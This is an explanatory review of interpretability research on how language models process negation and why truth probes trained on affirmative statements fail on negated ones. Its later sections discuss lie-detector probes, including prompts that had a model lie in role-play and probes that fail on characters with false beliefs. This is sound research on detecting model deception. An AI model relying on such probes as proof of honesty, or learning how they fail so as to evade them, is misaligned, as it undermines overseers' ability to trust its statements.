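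The two percentages make the comparison look more decisive than it is. The annotator had 90 chances per prompt to find a match, ten words in each of nine layers, and the instructions include an example that accepts "Remaining" as evidence of "not biodegradable". The logit lens may also miss much of the suppression. A head that suppresses "frog" by lowering its score would put it among the least favoured words, but a head that only stops passing on information about frogs would not.

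The last step takes place in the MLPs, the parts of each layer that work on one position at a time. Zhou and colleagues traced it to MLPs between about layers 17 and 25. They examined these MLPs with sparse autoencoders, which break an activation into a few recurring features. For a list of operating systems that are not open source, one feature favoured "Windows" and ".exe". But when they checked about 50 features by hand for each of 20 prompts, they found features of this kind for only eight prompts.

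### Anything but Madrid

A question like "What is not the capital of Spain?" is different because the model must avoid the one answer it has learned, Madrid, and can name almost any other city.

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, put such questions to eight models trained to follow instructions. They built 105,048 pairs from six existing benchmarks on facts, logical reasoning and images, using "not", "n't", "never" and "by no means". The models wrote their own answers instead of choosing between two candidates. Yoon and colleagues counted a repeated answer only when the model had answered the original question correctly. This addresses a problem with earlier tests that Kim, Koo and Lim had raised in *Semantic Inversion, Identical Replies*. A wrong answer to a negated question can come from mishandling the negation or from not knowing the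 fact.

The share of cases in which a model gave the same answer to the original question and its negation ranged from 37% for Gemma 3 27B to 71% for Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-5.6 Luna, a recent OpenAI model, gave the same answer to both in 52% of cases, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 40%, so the failure isn't limited to small or old models. When the answer changed, it was of the right kind (a city for a city, a colour for a colour) in 87% to 98% of cases.

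Yoon and colleagues found that, on average, the more confident a model was in its original answer, the more often it repeated that answer when the question was negated. If the model used its knowledge that Madrid is the capital of Spain to exclude Madrid, greater confidence should make repetition less common. Models also tend to give particular answers to negated questions. For example, a model that usually answers "Paris" when asked for something that is not a given country's capital will do well on Spain and badly on France. In 42 of the 44 combinations of model and benchmark that Yoon and colleagues could compare, repetition was more common when the original answer was the one the model tended to give to negated questions.

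The models may have repeated some of their answers because the questions were odd. Hardly anyone asks what is not the capital of Spain, and a model trained to be helpful might reasonably treat the "not" as a mistake. Yoon and colleagues removed ungrammatical or ambiguous questions but deliberately kept unusual ones. The 37% to 71% range is therefore a poor guide to how often these models would misread "not" in an ordinary request.

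### The negation signal

Yoon and colleagues examined the activations of four of the open models, most closely Gemma 3 12B, using only cases where the model had given a suitable alternative. For each pair of prompts, they subtracted the original prompt's activation from the negated prompt's activation at the last token. At layer 22, these difference vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.853 with their mean.

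That figure overstates how similar two of the difference vectors are to each other. If we scale $n$ difference vectors $u_i$ to length 1 and call their mean $m$, then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \cos(u_i,m)=\lVert m\rVert \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}u_i\cdot u_j=\lVert m\rVert^2$$

An average cosine of 0.853 with the mean corresponds to an average cosine of about 0.73 between pairs, assuming the original difference vectors had similar lengths. This is still high for questions that range from the capital of Spain to the colour of a shirt.

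The shared part could partly represent the presence of an extra word, because the original questions had no "indeed" to match the "not". Yoon and colleagues therefore tested what it does. They subtracted the mean difference $d$ from the negated prompt's activation $h$ at a single layer,

$$h'=h-\beta d$$

and let the model continue. With $\beta=1$, the original answer came back in up to 48.6% of cases. At layer 24 it came back in 41.8%, compared with 4.6% when they subtracted nothing. They call this direction the negation signal.

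Removing the negation signal worked about as well in Gemma 3 4B, where the original answer's rate of return rose from 13.8% to 40.1%. The rate rose only from 1.1% to 11.6% in Qwen3.5 9B and barely changed in Llama 3.1 8B, going from 19.6% to 19.7%. The Llama test removed the signal at layer 24, which was probably too late. Zhou and colleagues found that the base version of Llama moves its negation information at around layer 14, and when Yoon and colleagues compared layers, removal had its largest effect at layer 13. In a further test at layer 14, removal moved the gap between the log-probabilities of the two answers 21% of the way back to its un-negated value. The original answer still came back in only 21.3% of cases, so removing the signal in Llama shifts the probabilities of the answers but seldom changes which one the model gives.

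In Gemma 3 12B, information from "not" reaches the end of the prompt indirectly. It goes first to the words that define the kind of answer, such as "the capital of", at about layers 8 to 11. It then goes from those words and others to the last token at about layers 22 to 25. Replacing the direct connection between "not" and the last token with its counterpart from the un-negated prompt moved the log-probability gap by only 1.3%, compared with 21.9% for the connection from the words that define the kind of answer.

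After that, some heads draw less on "Spain", the word that leads to Madrid. In successful cases, one layer-31 head's attention to such words fell from 36.3% to 8.6%. Other heads draw more on "the capital of", which supports cities in general, and certain neurons (single numbers inside the MLPs) support one particular city. When Yoon and colleagues reset five heads and 256 neurons to their un-negated values, the original answer came back in 56.3% of cases. The log-probability gap moved 35.2% of the way back, compared with 2.2% when they reset randomly chosen components.

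They also used questions without negation to find two small parts of the activation, each with four dimensions. Swapping the first part between two questions changes the most likely kind of answer, for example from a city to a sport, while swapping the second changes which city is most likely. They then checked how "not" affected each part. It left the first largely the same but moved the second towards the model's usual answer. Within a given kind of answer, the direction of this movement was similar whatever the original answer had been. Gemma's activation for "What is not the capital of Spain?" thus looks more like one for "a city, preferably the usual one" than one for "any city except Madrid".

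### Why models repeat the original answer

When the model repeats "Madrid", these changes are smaller. The head at layer 31 reduced its attention only from 38.1% to 17.2%. Doubling the change in the 256 neurons reduced repetition in a set of failed cases from 100% to 58.6%, so in many of them the neurons had changed in the right direction but by too little.

Yoon and colleagues suggest that the correction is too weak because support for the original answer is too strong. Their confidence results fit this explanation, but a more direct test didn't. They measured how much the heads that retrieve the original answer contributed to it when the question wasn't negated. In all four models, this contribution was no greater in failures than in successes.

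The idea of a weak correction did lead to an effective repair. They retrained Gemma 3 12B towards an exaggerated version of its own response to "not":

$$\widetilde{\text{logit}}=\text{logit}(x)+\beta\,[\text{logit}(x^{\text{neg}})-\text{logit}(x)]$$

Here $x$ is the original question, $x^{\text{neg}}$ is the negated one, and $\beta$ is larger when the model is more confident in its original answer. Training did not require specifying which alternative answer the model should give. It raised the proportion of answers that changed under negation from 58% to 97% on the benchmark used for training and from 47% to 85% on the other benchmarks, with little loss of general ability.

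### Do the two accounts conflict?

Zhou and colleagues find that models mostly construct a representation of "not Y", but that separate attention heads in late layers then interfere with the correct answer. Yoon and colleagues find that models weaken the retrieval of the original answer and produce a default answer instead, and that failures occur when the retrieval is not weakened enough.

Their tasks probably explain much of the difference. "Not a gas" is a useful concept because it leaves solids and liquids, which have names and typical examples. "Not the capital of Spain" rules out one city and leaves thousands with nothing else in common, so representing that set would hardly help a model choose an answer. Suppressing Madrid and falling back on Paris takes little computation and is usually right. This isn't construction in Zhou and colleagues' sense, because the choice of Paris doesn't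 depend on Spain.

*How Language Models Compute Negation*, which is separate from the work by Zhou and colleagues despite its title, also supports this reading. It too used factual prompts with a single right answer, on Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models. It reports that "not" first combines with the information about the relation (being the capital of something), reaches the final position in the middle to late layers, and then moves the model away from the original answer, notably by reducing attention to the subject (Spain). This closely matches what Yoon and colleagues report. But both studies rely on Gemma 3, while Zhou and colleagues used older base models, so the choice of model could explain some of the agreement. No one seems to have run both kinds of prompt through the same model with the same measurements.

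Differences in method matter too. Zhou and colleagues looked for suppression among the words that attention pushes down, whereas Yoon and colleagues looked at where heads direct their attention and found suppression there. The neurons that seem to promote an alternative also do a lot of suppressing. When Yoon and colleagues doubled these neurons' response to negation, the log-probability of the original answer fell by 8.26 and that of the alternative fell by 1.06. Resetting the neurons to their un-negated values made the alternative less likely and the original more likely, so the neurons both promote the alternative and suppress the original.

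Both studies find that the word "not" first changes the activations at nearby words, and that the middle layers then carry the result to the position where the model answers. Both also find that a wrong answer doesn't show that the model failed to process the negation. The late heads that bring back "frog" in one study could be the same type as those that keep attending to "Spain" in the other, though nobody has checked. These findings concern how a model continues a prompt. Separate tests are needed to determine whether its activations also show that a negated statement is true.

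### Invented words

A model might get from "not a gas" to "solid" because the two often appear together in text, without a general grasp of negation. In *Decoding Logical Negation in Large Language Models*, Tariq, Cong and colleagues tested Gemma 2 27B with invented words, which have no such associations. Using sparse autoencoders, they found a small set of features at layer 10 that respond to "no", "never", "fail" and "un-" alike, and they could reverse the model's logical state by intervening on these features. Removing early features weakened later representations by about 40%. If this holds up, the model has something closer to a general "not" than a detector for one word. The result is preliminary, from a workshop study of a single model, and needs repeating with other models and other invented vocabularies.

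Tariq and colleagues also tested GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model, which was close to random on their artificial logic tasks. *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (2026) reports that the same internal mechanism in that model handles "never", "doesn't", "cannot" and similar phrases. The two findings are compatible, because a model can respond to several forms of negation in familiar sentences and still fail when the words are unfamiliar.

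### Negation in the human brain

Zhou and colleagues cite brain research in support of construction, but one of the studies they cite, *Negation mitigates rather than inverts the neural representations of adjectives* by Zuanazzi, Ripollés and colleagues (2024), fits suppression better. In it, 78 people read phrases such as "really not good" and moved a mouse to rate them on a scale from "bad" to "good". With negated phrases, the cursor first drifted towards the adjective's own side and turned towards the opposite side only about 700 milliseconds after the adjective appeared. It never went as far towards that side as it did for the opposite adjective itself. A further 55 people showed the same pattern. Zuanazzi and colleagues then recorded magnetic signals from the brains of 26 people and trained a classifier to tell adjectives like "bad" from ones like "good" in phrases without "not". The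 classifier still tended to label "not bad" as "bad", which it wouldn't have done if the brain represented "not bad" as "good". A classifier trained on both kinds of phrase was less accurate on the negated ones, though only for about 60 milliseconds. Negation thus seems to weaken an adjective's meaning rather than reverse it. Coopmans, Mai and Martin (2024), in *"Not" in the brain and behavior*, point out that adjectives on a scale are a special case, because negating a whole sentence has an all-or-nothing effect on when it is true.

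## Why did truth probes trained on plain statements fail on negated ones?

In 2023, a probe that had done well on affirmative statements failed badly on negated ones. A probe that detects truth should work on both, because "The city of Paris is not in Japan" and "The city of Paris is in France" are both true. Researchers have been trying to explain the failure since then.

### A probe trained on affirmative statements

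In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) wanted to detect a language model's false statements from its activations. They assembled 6,084 true and false sentences about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. They built most of the sentences from tables. For example, they made "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" false by replacing the 1 with a number from another row, such as 34. For the scientific facts, they asked ChatGPT for well-known facts and then for the opposite of each one, such as "The sky is often clear when it's going to rain". Few of the sentences contained a negation.

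Their probe was a small neural network with three hidden layers, so it could combine an activation's numbers in more complicated ways than a linear probe can. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth. At the best layer, its average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7b, a Meta model from 2022, and 83% for Llama 2 7B. Asking OPT directly whether the statements were true, with a few solved examples in the prompt, gave 54% accuracy.

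A probe that works on a new topic hasn't just memorised facts about animals or companies, but it may still rely on a feature that correlates with truth in all six topics. Azaria and Mitchell also published the probe's scores for 17 extra sentences, two of them negated. On a scale where 1 means true, "Humans don't need water" scored 0.03 and "Jennifer Aniston is not an actress" scored 0.08. Both scores are correct, but both sentences are false, so a probe that gave every negated sentence a low score would have done just as well.

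### Adding "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated the experiment on three of the last nine layers of LLaMA 30b, an earlier 60-layer Meta model. They then negated some of the statements about scientific facts and companies, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

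| Test statements | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Layer 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts, affirmative | 81.0% | 82.1% | 82.6% |
| Facts, negated | 37.3% | 37.3% | 40.8% |
| Facts, negated, after extra training | 60.1% | 56.8% | 52.6% |
| Companies, affirmative | 74.2% | 76.6% | 72.2% |
| Companies, negated | 43.1% | 46.0% | 55.5% |
| Companies, negated, after extra training | 59.6% | 62.9% | 56.7% |

When the probes were trained on affirmative statements, five of the six results on negated statements were worse than guessing. Levinstein and Herrmann then added the affirmative versions of the test statements to the training data, along with negated statements from the other topic. The probe tested on "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" had therefore been trained on "The earth orbits the sun" and on 550 negated statements about companies, but it still did only a little better than guessing.

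Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the original probes had probably found some feature that correlates with truth in the training data, rather than a representation of truth itself. They compared this to an image classifier that has only seen cows on grass and camels on sand. It may call a cow on sand a camel, because the background was enough to get every training example right.

The results after extra training are weaker evidence for this than they look. The 550 negated sentences made up only about 3% of the training data, since one of the affirmative datasets alone had 10,000 sentences. A probe could get nearly all the negated sentences wrong and still fit the data well.

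Levinstein and Herrmann list several features that the probes might have learned instead of truth. One is "true and contains no negation". A probe for this feature would call every negated statement false and be right about half the time. The probes for facts did clearly worse than that, so they must have got some negated statements backwards. Another possibility is that the probes ignored "not" completely. A probe that was right on 81% of the affirmative facts should then have been right on only 19% of the negated ones. The actual accuracy on negated facts was 37.3%, which is between the two predictions, so the probes may have done some of both. "Commonly believed", another feature on the list, wouldn't explain the failure, since it is commonly believed that Paris is not in Japan.

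### Opposite directions, then right angles, then agreement

Marks and Tegmark considered the statements in these two studies confusing and built simpler datasets. Their cities dataset has 1,496 statements of the form "The city of Paris is in France", with one true and one false statement per city. They drew the false countries in proportion to how often each country appeared in the true statements, so a probe couldn't do well by learning that statements ending in "China" are usually true. Their neg_cities dataset adds "not" to each of these statements.

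Marks and Tegmark visualised the activations with principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most. As they explain in an interactive guide to their results, this turns points in 5,120 dimensions into a flat picture. The method doesn't use the truth labels, so if the true and false statements separate in the picture, truth, or something correlated with it, must be one of the main ways the activations differ.

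In Llama 2 13B, true and false statements separated within each dataset. In early layers, the direction from false to true was opposite in the cities and neg_cities datasets. The two directions were roughly at right angles by layer 12 and pointed the same way in later layers.

A probe trained on statements about cities could therefore rank negated statements correctly, backwards or no better than chance, depending on the layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports the same pattern, with an AUROC near 0 on negated statements in layers 4 to 10 and good results in the middle layers.

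### Close association

Marks and Tegmark suggest that the early layers represent something like "close association". Paris and France are closely associated, even in "The city of Paris is not in France". Affirmative statements that pair closely associated things are true, so a probe that detects association also separates true affirmative statements from false ones. Negating a statement reverses its truth but leaves the association intact, so the same probe labels true negated statements false and false ones true.

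We can write a statement's truth as $t=a\times p$, where $t$ is 1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false, $a$ is 1 if the city and country go together and −1 if they don't, and $p$ is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. A linear probe can't compute this product from $a$ and $p$. Its score, $w_1a+w_2p+b$, would have to be positive for both kinds of true statement and negative for both kinds of false statement. But the scores for the two kinds of true statement add up to $2b$, and so do the scores for the two kinds of false statement, so $2b$ would have to be both positive and negative. If a linear probe works on a mixture of affirmative and negated statements, the model must already have combined the association with the "not".

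Yetman replies to Levinstein and Herrmann that a probe for a feature correlated with truth still shows that the activations carry information about truth, even if only indirectly. This is correct for affirmative statements. But in an even mixture of affirmative and negated statements, half of those with closely associated terms are true and half are false, so association is informative about truth only if we also know whether the statement contains "not".

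The idea of two competing features also explains why the directions rotate. Suppose that truth shifts activations by an amount $\alpha$ along one direction, $f^+$, and that association shifts them by $\beta$ along another direction, $f^-$, at right angles to the first. The direction from false to true is then $\alpha f^+ + \beta f^-$ in cities and $\alpha f^+ - \beta f^-$ in neg_cities, and the cosine between the two is

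$$\frac{\alpha^2-\beta^2}{\alpha^2+\beta^2}$$

The cosine is −1 when only association is present and 0 when association and truth are equally strong, and it approaches 1 as truth becomes dominant. The three stages in Llama 2 13B are what we would expect if association came first and truth gradually became stronger than it. Marks and Tegmark offer this as an interpretation and didn't measure association separately. Bürger and colleagues later developed a related explanation with two truth directions, one of which reverses under negation.

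Levinstein and Herrmann probed the last layers of their model, where we might expect truth to have overtaken association, and still got accuracies below 50%. Their choice of layers may be part of the reason. Azaria and Mitchell's probe was most accurate around the middle of both models and noticeably worse at the last layer, which they think is mainly devoted to predicting the next token. The model and the statements were different too, so we can't tell from these studies which difference matters.

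### "Larger than" and "smaller than"

The same reversal occurs with opposite words such as "larger" and "smaller", without the word "not". Marks and Tegmark made 1,980 statements such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", and another 1,980 with "smaller". In Llama 2 7B, the statements clustered by superficial features, such as whether they contained "eighty". In the 13B model, true and false statements separated, but in opposite directions for "larger" and "smaller". In the 70B model, they separated in the same direction for both words.

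The cause here is more likely to be a feature for whether the first number is larger than to be close association, since sixty-one isn't associated with seventy-four in the way that Paris is with France. When the first number is larger, "larger than" statements are true and "smaller than" statements are false, so a probe for this feature would reverse between the two datasets. Marks and Tegmark conclude more generally that larger models represent more abstract features, and that a single model may go through a similar progression from its early to its later layers.

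### Training on statements and their opposites

If a probe's training data includes both cities and neg_cities, association no longer predicts the labels. The directions for the two datasets, $\alpha f^+ + \beta f^-$ and $\alpha f^+ - \beta f^-$, add up to $2\alpha f^+$, so the association term cancels and only the truth term remains. Training on "larger" and "smaller" together should help for the same reason.

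Marks and Tegmark tested this by training probes on one dataset, or on a dataset together with its opposite, and measuring their accuracy on all the others. Adding neg_cities to cities raised the average accuracy, mostly because the probes did better on negated statements about the meanings of Spanish words. Training on some sentences with "not" therefore mainly helped the probes classify other sentences with "not". That improvement is useful, but it's weak evidence for a general representation of truth.

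Training probes on number statements with "smaller than" as well as "larger than" also improved their accuracy on other datasets, although neither kind contains "not" or looks much like the test statements. In the 13B and 70B models, probes trained on both kinds were right about more than 95% of affirmative statements such as "The Spanish word 'imaginar' means 'to imagine'". This held for all three training methods that Marks and Tegmark tried. Word association would also give the right answers for these statements, but it's hard to see how a probe could learn to detect it from comparisons of two numbers.

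One result went against the cancellation argument. In the 70B model, the probe that subtracts the average false activation from the average true one did poorly after training on cities and neg_cities together, but well after training on the two kinds of number comparison. Marks and Tegmark had no explanation for this, and the formula above doesn't explain it either, so these activations must contain more than two features at right angles.

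Truth and its correlates can also diverge without negation. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight earlier probes on answers that models gave while playing characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists, and many of the probes failed. The researchers call for training data in which truth isn't correlated with other concepts. Adding neg_cities removes the correlation between truth and association.

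### Probable text and true text

A probe could also be detecting how probable a text is. Azaria and Mitchell had argued against this because a sentence's probability depends heavily on its length and on how common its words are. For example, OPT assigned a much higher probability to "The Earth is flat" than to "The world is round and rotates", while their probe correctly scored the second higher.

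But when all the statements follow one template, differences in length and wording mostly disappear, and probability becomes a good guide to truth. Marks and Tegmark calculated the correlation between the two, using the probabilities that Llama 2 70B assigns:

| Statements | Affirmative | Negated |
|---|---|---|
| Cities and countries | 0.85 | −0.63 |
| Spanish words | 0.95 | −0.89 |

Among negated statements, false ones tend to be more probable, so truth and probability are negatively correlated. After "The city of Paris is not in", for example, the model assigns "France" the highest probability of any country. The same tendency makes models still answer "Madrid" when asked what is not the capital of Spain. A probe that detects probable text would therefore do well on affirmative statements and badly on negated ones, much like a probe that detects association.

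To check whether probability alone could explain their results, Marks and Tegmark built a dataset with no facts. They had LLaMA 13B generate 10,000 pieces of text and ended each one with either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. They then trained probes to tell likely endings from unlikely ones and tested them on the true and false statements.

The probes were accurate on affirmative statements about Spanish words, where probability and truth are very strongly correlated. They did worse on other datasets, and fell below chance where the correlation is negative. Probes trained on true and false statements transferred better, so they must have been using something besides the text's probability.

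This doesn't rule out association. Whether a Python question ends in a likely token has little to do with whether two names belong together, so a probe trained on these endings may not detect association at all. The agreement between the cities and neg_cities directions in later layers is better evidence against it, because a direction that only tracked association would have to reverse. Even then, the direction could track what is commonly believed rather than what is true, and Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their simple statements can't distinguish the two.

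### The same failure in newer models

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) questioned Levinstein and Herrmann's conclusion and proposed that a probe's success on negated statements depends more on the language model than on the probe. Laubrock has since found evidence in two open models, OLMo 2 and Apertus, that the model matters. In each model, Laubrock tested whether a probe trained on simple statements worked on negated statements about cities, using activations from two thirds of the way through the layers.

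Laubrock measured the results with $d'$, the gap between the average scores of true and false statements relative to how much the scores vary. A negative value means that the false statements scored higher. In the base models, probes trained on simple statements had a $d'$ of −1.28 for OLMo 2 and −1.43 for Apertus. Laubrock thinks they detected whether the city and country belong together and ignored the "not", as Marks and Tegmark had suggested for the early layers of Llama 2. Yet probes could decode the truth of the negated statements perfectly from the same base models, so the models contained information that the probes trained on simple statements did not detect. After developers fine-tuned the models on example answers, probes trained on simple statements had a positive $d'$, 0.69 for OLMo 2 and 3.05 for Apertus.

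## Is there a truth direction that negation does not reverse?

Probes trained on affirmative statements often rank negated ones backwards, even in models whose activations contain enough information to rank both correctly. Bürger and colleagues explain this with two truth directions in the same activation. Along the general truth direction, $t_G$, true statements score higher than false ones whether or not they contain "not". Along the polarity-sensitive truth direction, $t_P$, true statements score higher than false ones when affirmative and lower when negated.

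### Four kinds of statement

Their model approximates a statement's activation $a$ as

$$a\approx\mu+\tau\,t_G+\tau p\,t_P$$

Here $\tau$ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, $p$ is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one, and $\mu$ is the average activation of the dataset that the statement comes from. Affirmative and negated statements about cities count as separate datasets with separate averages, so $\mu$ accounts for both the topic and the presence of "not". The rest depends only on truth and polarity:

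| Statement | $\tau$ | $p$ | $\tau p$ | Activation minus $\mu$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The city of Paris is in France. | 1 | 1 | 1 | $t_G+t_P$ |
| The city of Paris is in Japan. | −1 | 1 | −1 | $-t_G-t_P$ |
| The city of Paris is not in Japan. | 1 | −1 | −1 | $t_G-t_P$ |
| The city of Paris is not in France. | −1 | −1 | 1 | $-t_G+t_P$ |

Going from false to true changes the activation by $2(t_G+t_P)$ for affirmative statements and by $2(t_G-t_P)$ for negated ones. If the training data is all affirmative, $p$ is always 1, so $t_G$ and $t_P$ always appear added together. A probe trained on this data can't separate them and learns roughly their sum, which Bürger and colleagues call the affirmative truth direction, $t_A$.

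As with truth and association, how $t_A$ ranks negated statements depends on which of its two parts, $t_G$ or $t_P$, is longer. After subtracting $\mu$, a true negated statement scores $(t_G+t_P)\cdot(t_G-t_P)=\lVert t_G\rVert^2-\lVert t_P\rVert^2$, and a false one scores the negative of this. So the ranking is correct when $t_G$ is longer, backwards when $t_P$ is longer, and no better than chance when they are equally long.

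### Fitting the directions

Bürger and colleagues choose the $t_G$ and $t_P$ that minimise the total squared distance between the real activations and the approximations:

$$\sum\lVert a-\mu-\tau\,t_G-\tau p\,t_P\rVert^2$$

They use equal numbers of statements from every dataset, which makes the solution simple. $t_G$ is the average of $\tau(a-\mu)$, and $t_P$ is the average of $\tau p(a-\mu)$. We get the same result by finding one truth direction for affirmative statements, $t_A$, and another for negated statements, $t_N$, then taking half their sum and half their difference:

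$$t_G=\frac{t_A+t_N}{2}\qquad t_P=\frac{t_A-t_N}{2}$$

Any two vectors have a half-sum and a half-difference, so the fit would return a "$t_G$" even if the model had no general representation of truth. Evidence for such a representation has to come from statements not used in the fit. Bürger and colleagues used statements on six topics (city locations, Spanish words, chemical symbols, animal classes, inventors' home countries, and scientific facts) and a negated version of each. They fitted the directions on five topics and tested them on the sixth.

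In layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, the AUROC along $t_G$ was close to 1 for both affirmative and negated statements. Along $t_P$, it was close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones. With all topics and both polarities combined, the AUROC along $t_G$ was 0.98.

They found a similar pattern in five other models: the base version of LLaMA3-8B, LLaMA2-13B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-7B and Gemma-2-27B. The pattern was less clear in Gemma-7B, and they note that classifying that model's statements with both directions would be much more accurate than with $t_G$ alone.

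A probe can handle "not" without this model. Ordinary logistic regression, trained on both polarities after centring, found a direction that separated these statements about as well as $t_G$. But $t_G$ did better on less similar text. Bürger and colleagues had LLaMA3-8B-Instruct play roles, such as an estate agent selling a house with a hidden termite problem, and picked out 49 clear lies and 55 clearly truthful replies. The AUROC for telling the two apart was about 1.00 along $t_G$, the basis of their lie detector, and about 0.86 along the logistic regression direction.

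### Are two directions enough?

To count the truth directions, Bürger and colleagues separately averaged the centred activations of the true and false statements in each dataset, then applied principal component analysis to the averages. With affirmative statements alone, one direction accounted for about 60% of the variance. With negated statements included, two directions accounted for more than 60%, and these nearly coincided with $t_G$ and $t_P$ (cosines of 0.98 and 0.97). Adding German translations, or statements joined by "and" or "or", didn't produce a third direction of comparable size.

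But after they removed both directions from the activations, a new probe could still separate true statements about cities from false ones, though it failed on other topics. So each topic seems to have its own features that correlate with truth. When they added statements joined by "and" to this probe's training data, it worked again on "and" and "or" statements about other topics, so there may be further structure that isn't specific to a topic. They claim only that truth takes up at least two dimensions.

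### What $t_P$ detects

In the table, $\tau p$ is 1 for both sentences about France and −1 for both sentences about Japan. So $t_P$ detects whether the city and the country go together, regardless of whether the statement contains "not". Marks and Tegmark suspected this "close association" in early layers.

Number comparisons test this reading. "Fifty-one is larger than sixty-seven" is affirmative, so the formula predicts that true and false statements of this kind will separate along both directions. In LLaMA3-8B, they separated only along $t_G$. Bürger and colleagues infer that the model treats these statements as neither affirmative nor negated, which corresponds to $p = 0$. This is also why they describe truth with $t_G$ and $t_P$ rather than separate directions for affirmative and negated statements.

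A simpler explanation is that $t_P$ follows association. The two numbers aren't associated, whichever is larger, so a direction for association wouldn't separate true comparisons from false ones. Nobody seems to have tested the two explanations against each other. One test would use affirmative statements that are true but pair things that rarely occur together, since these should score high on $t_P$ only if it follows truth.

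### A stage in processing

For each model, Bürger and colleagues used only the layer where the gap between true and false statements was largest relative to the variation within each group. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Angelos Poulis, Mark Crovella and Evimaria Terzi looked at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a slightly later version of the same model, and measured how much of the truth-related variance each direction explained.

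At layer 7, $t_P$ explained about 0.38 of this variance and $t_G$ only about 0.1. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues studied, the two were equal at about 0.33. By layer 16, $t_G$ explained more, and the share explained by $t_P$ was shrinking.

These shares fit both the reversal that Poulis and colleagues found in layers 4 to 10, where $t_P$ is the longer direction, and the recovery in the middle layers. At layer 12, the two directions are about equally long, so the formula predicts that a probe trained on affirmative statements does no better than chance on negated ones.

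Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-direction structure reflects a transitional stage in the model's processing and is not a universal property of truth directions. The results from six models don't refute this, because Bürger and colleagues chose each model's layer by the same criterion and may have examined all six at the same stage. The criticism applies more to the pair of directions than to $t_G$, whose share grows as $t_P$ fades.

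The claim by Poulis and colleagues that early probes mainly capture the polarity of a sentence is misleading. A probe for polarity would give "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan" the same score, but early probes separate such statements almost perfectly, so they are more likely to be detecting association.

We also can't assume that every model recovers by the middle layers. Poulis and colleagues tested four models, all fine-tuned to follow instructions, while the base models that Laubrock tested still hadn't recovered two thirds of the way through their layers.

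### Does it take a capable model?

*Probing the Geometry of Truth*, by Yuntai Bao and six co-authors, compares eight Llama models. For each of the same six topics, the researchers trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on the negated versions.

| Models | Topics on which the probes carried over to negation |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
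| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruct | 6 of 6 |

Bao and colleagues conclude that only capable models represent truth consistently under negation. They also report that $t_A$ and $t_G$ become more alike as capability increases, which in the formula means $t_P$ gets shorter relative to $t_G$.

The counts are a weak measure because Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success. When $t_G$ and $t_P$ are about equally long, as they appear to be in Llama-3.1-8B at layer 12, small differences between topics would push the AUROC just above 0.5 on some topics and just below it on others. They also probed only one layer of each model. A weaker model might represent truth consistently a few layers later, so the counts would partly measure how early this happens. Llama-2-7B is a different case because its activations at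 the chosen layer hardly separated true from false on any topic except Spanish words.

In 4,096 dimensions, a probe might find a direction that separates the training statements by chance. Bao and colleagues tested for this by replacing the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers. Probes for statements about animals then had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.58 on new statements, compared with 1.0 for the real model, so the probes aren't creating the truth direction by themselves.

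Two other results are consistent with the idea that $t_P$ matters less in larger models or later layers. The first is from *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026), a July preprint by a single independent researcher. It covers 14 small models but tests polarity on only one, Qwen2.5-1.5B. At layer 14 of 28, the affirmative direction $t_A$ had an AUROC of 0.981 on affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones, while $t_G$ had an AUROC of 0.954 on negated statements. The cosine between $t_A$ and $t_N$ was −0.415. If $t_A$ and $t_N$ are about equally long, $t_P$ must be roughly 1.6 times as long as $t_G$, so this small model is still in the early stage halfway through its layers.

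Vicidomini also found $t_P$ in this model without labeling which statements were negated. The method subtracts the activation of the false version of each fact from that of the true version, then finds the direction along which these differences are largest, ignoring their signs. According to the formula, the differences are $2(t_G+t_P)$ or $2(t_G-t_P)$, so this direction should be close to whichever of $t_G$ and $t_P$ is longer. The direction found had a cosine of 0.959 with $t_P$ and 0.157 with $t_G$. Using the strongest difference between true and false statements as this model's truth direction would therefore give a direction that reverses under negation.

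The second result is from a much larger model, Qwen3-32B. *Social Priors* (2026), a study of how descriptions of AI users affect trust and cooperation in language models, applies the method from Bürger and colleagues to this model. At layer 49, $t_G$ had an AUROC of 1.0 among affirmative statements and 1.0 among negated ones.

### Harder statements

A direction that negation does not reverse can still fail on other kinds of statement. Poulis and colleagues tested this with statements that take more steps to check, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund", which is true. A probe trained on five-city statements like this one had an AUROC of only 0.82 on new ones. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five. The problem began at three cities, probably because a model can check a list of two by looking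 up each city separately, without counting.

The results for arithmetic were similar. In layer 25, a probe could distinguish correct sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" from incorrect ones, but probes did much worse on sums with two or three operations. A probe trained on two operations had an AUROC below 0.65 when tested on three.

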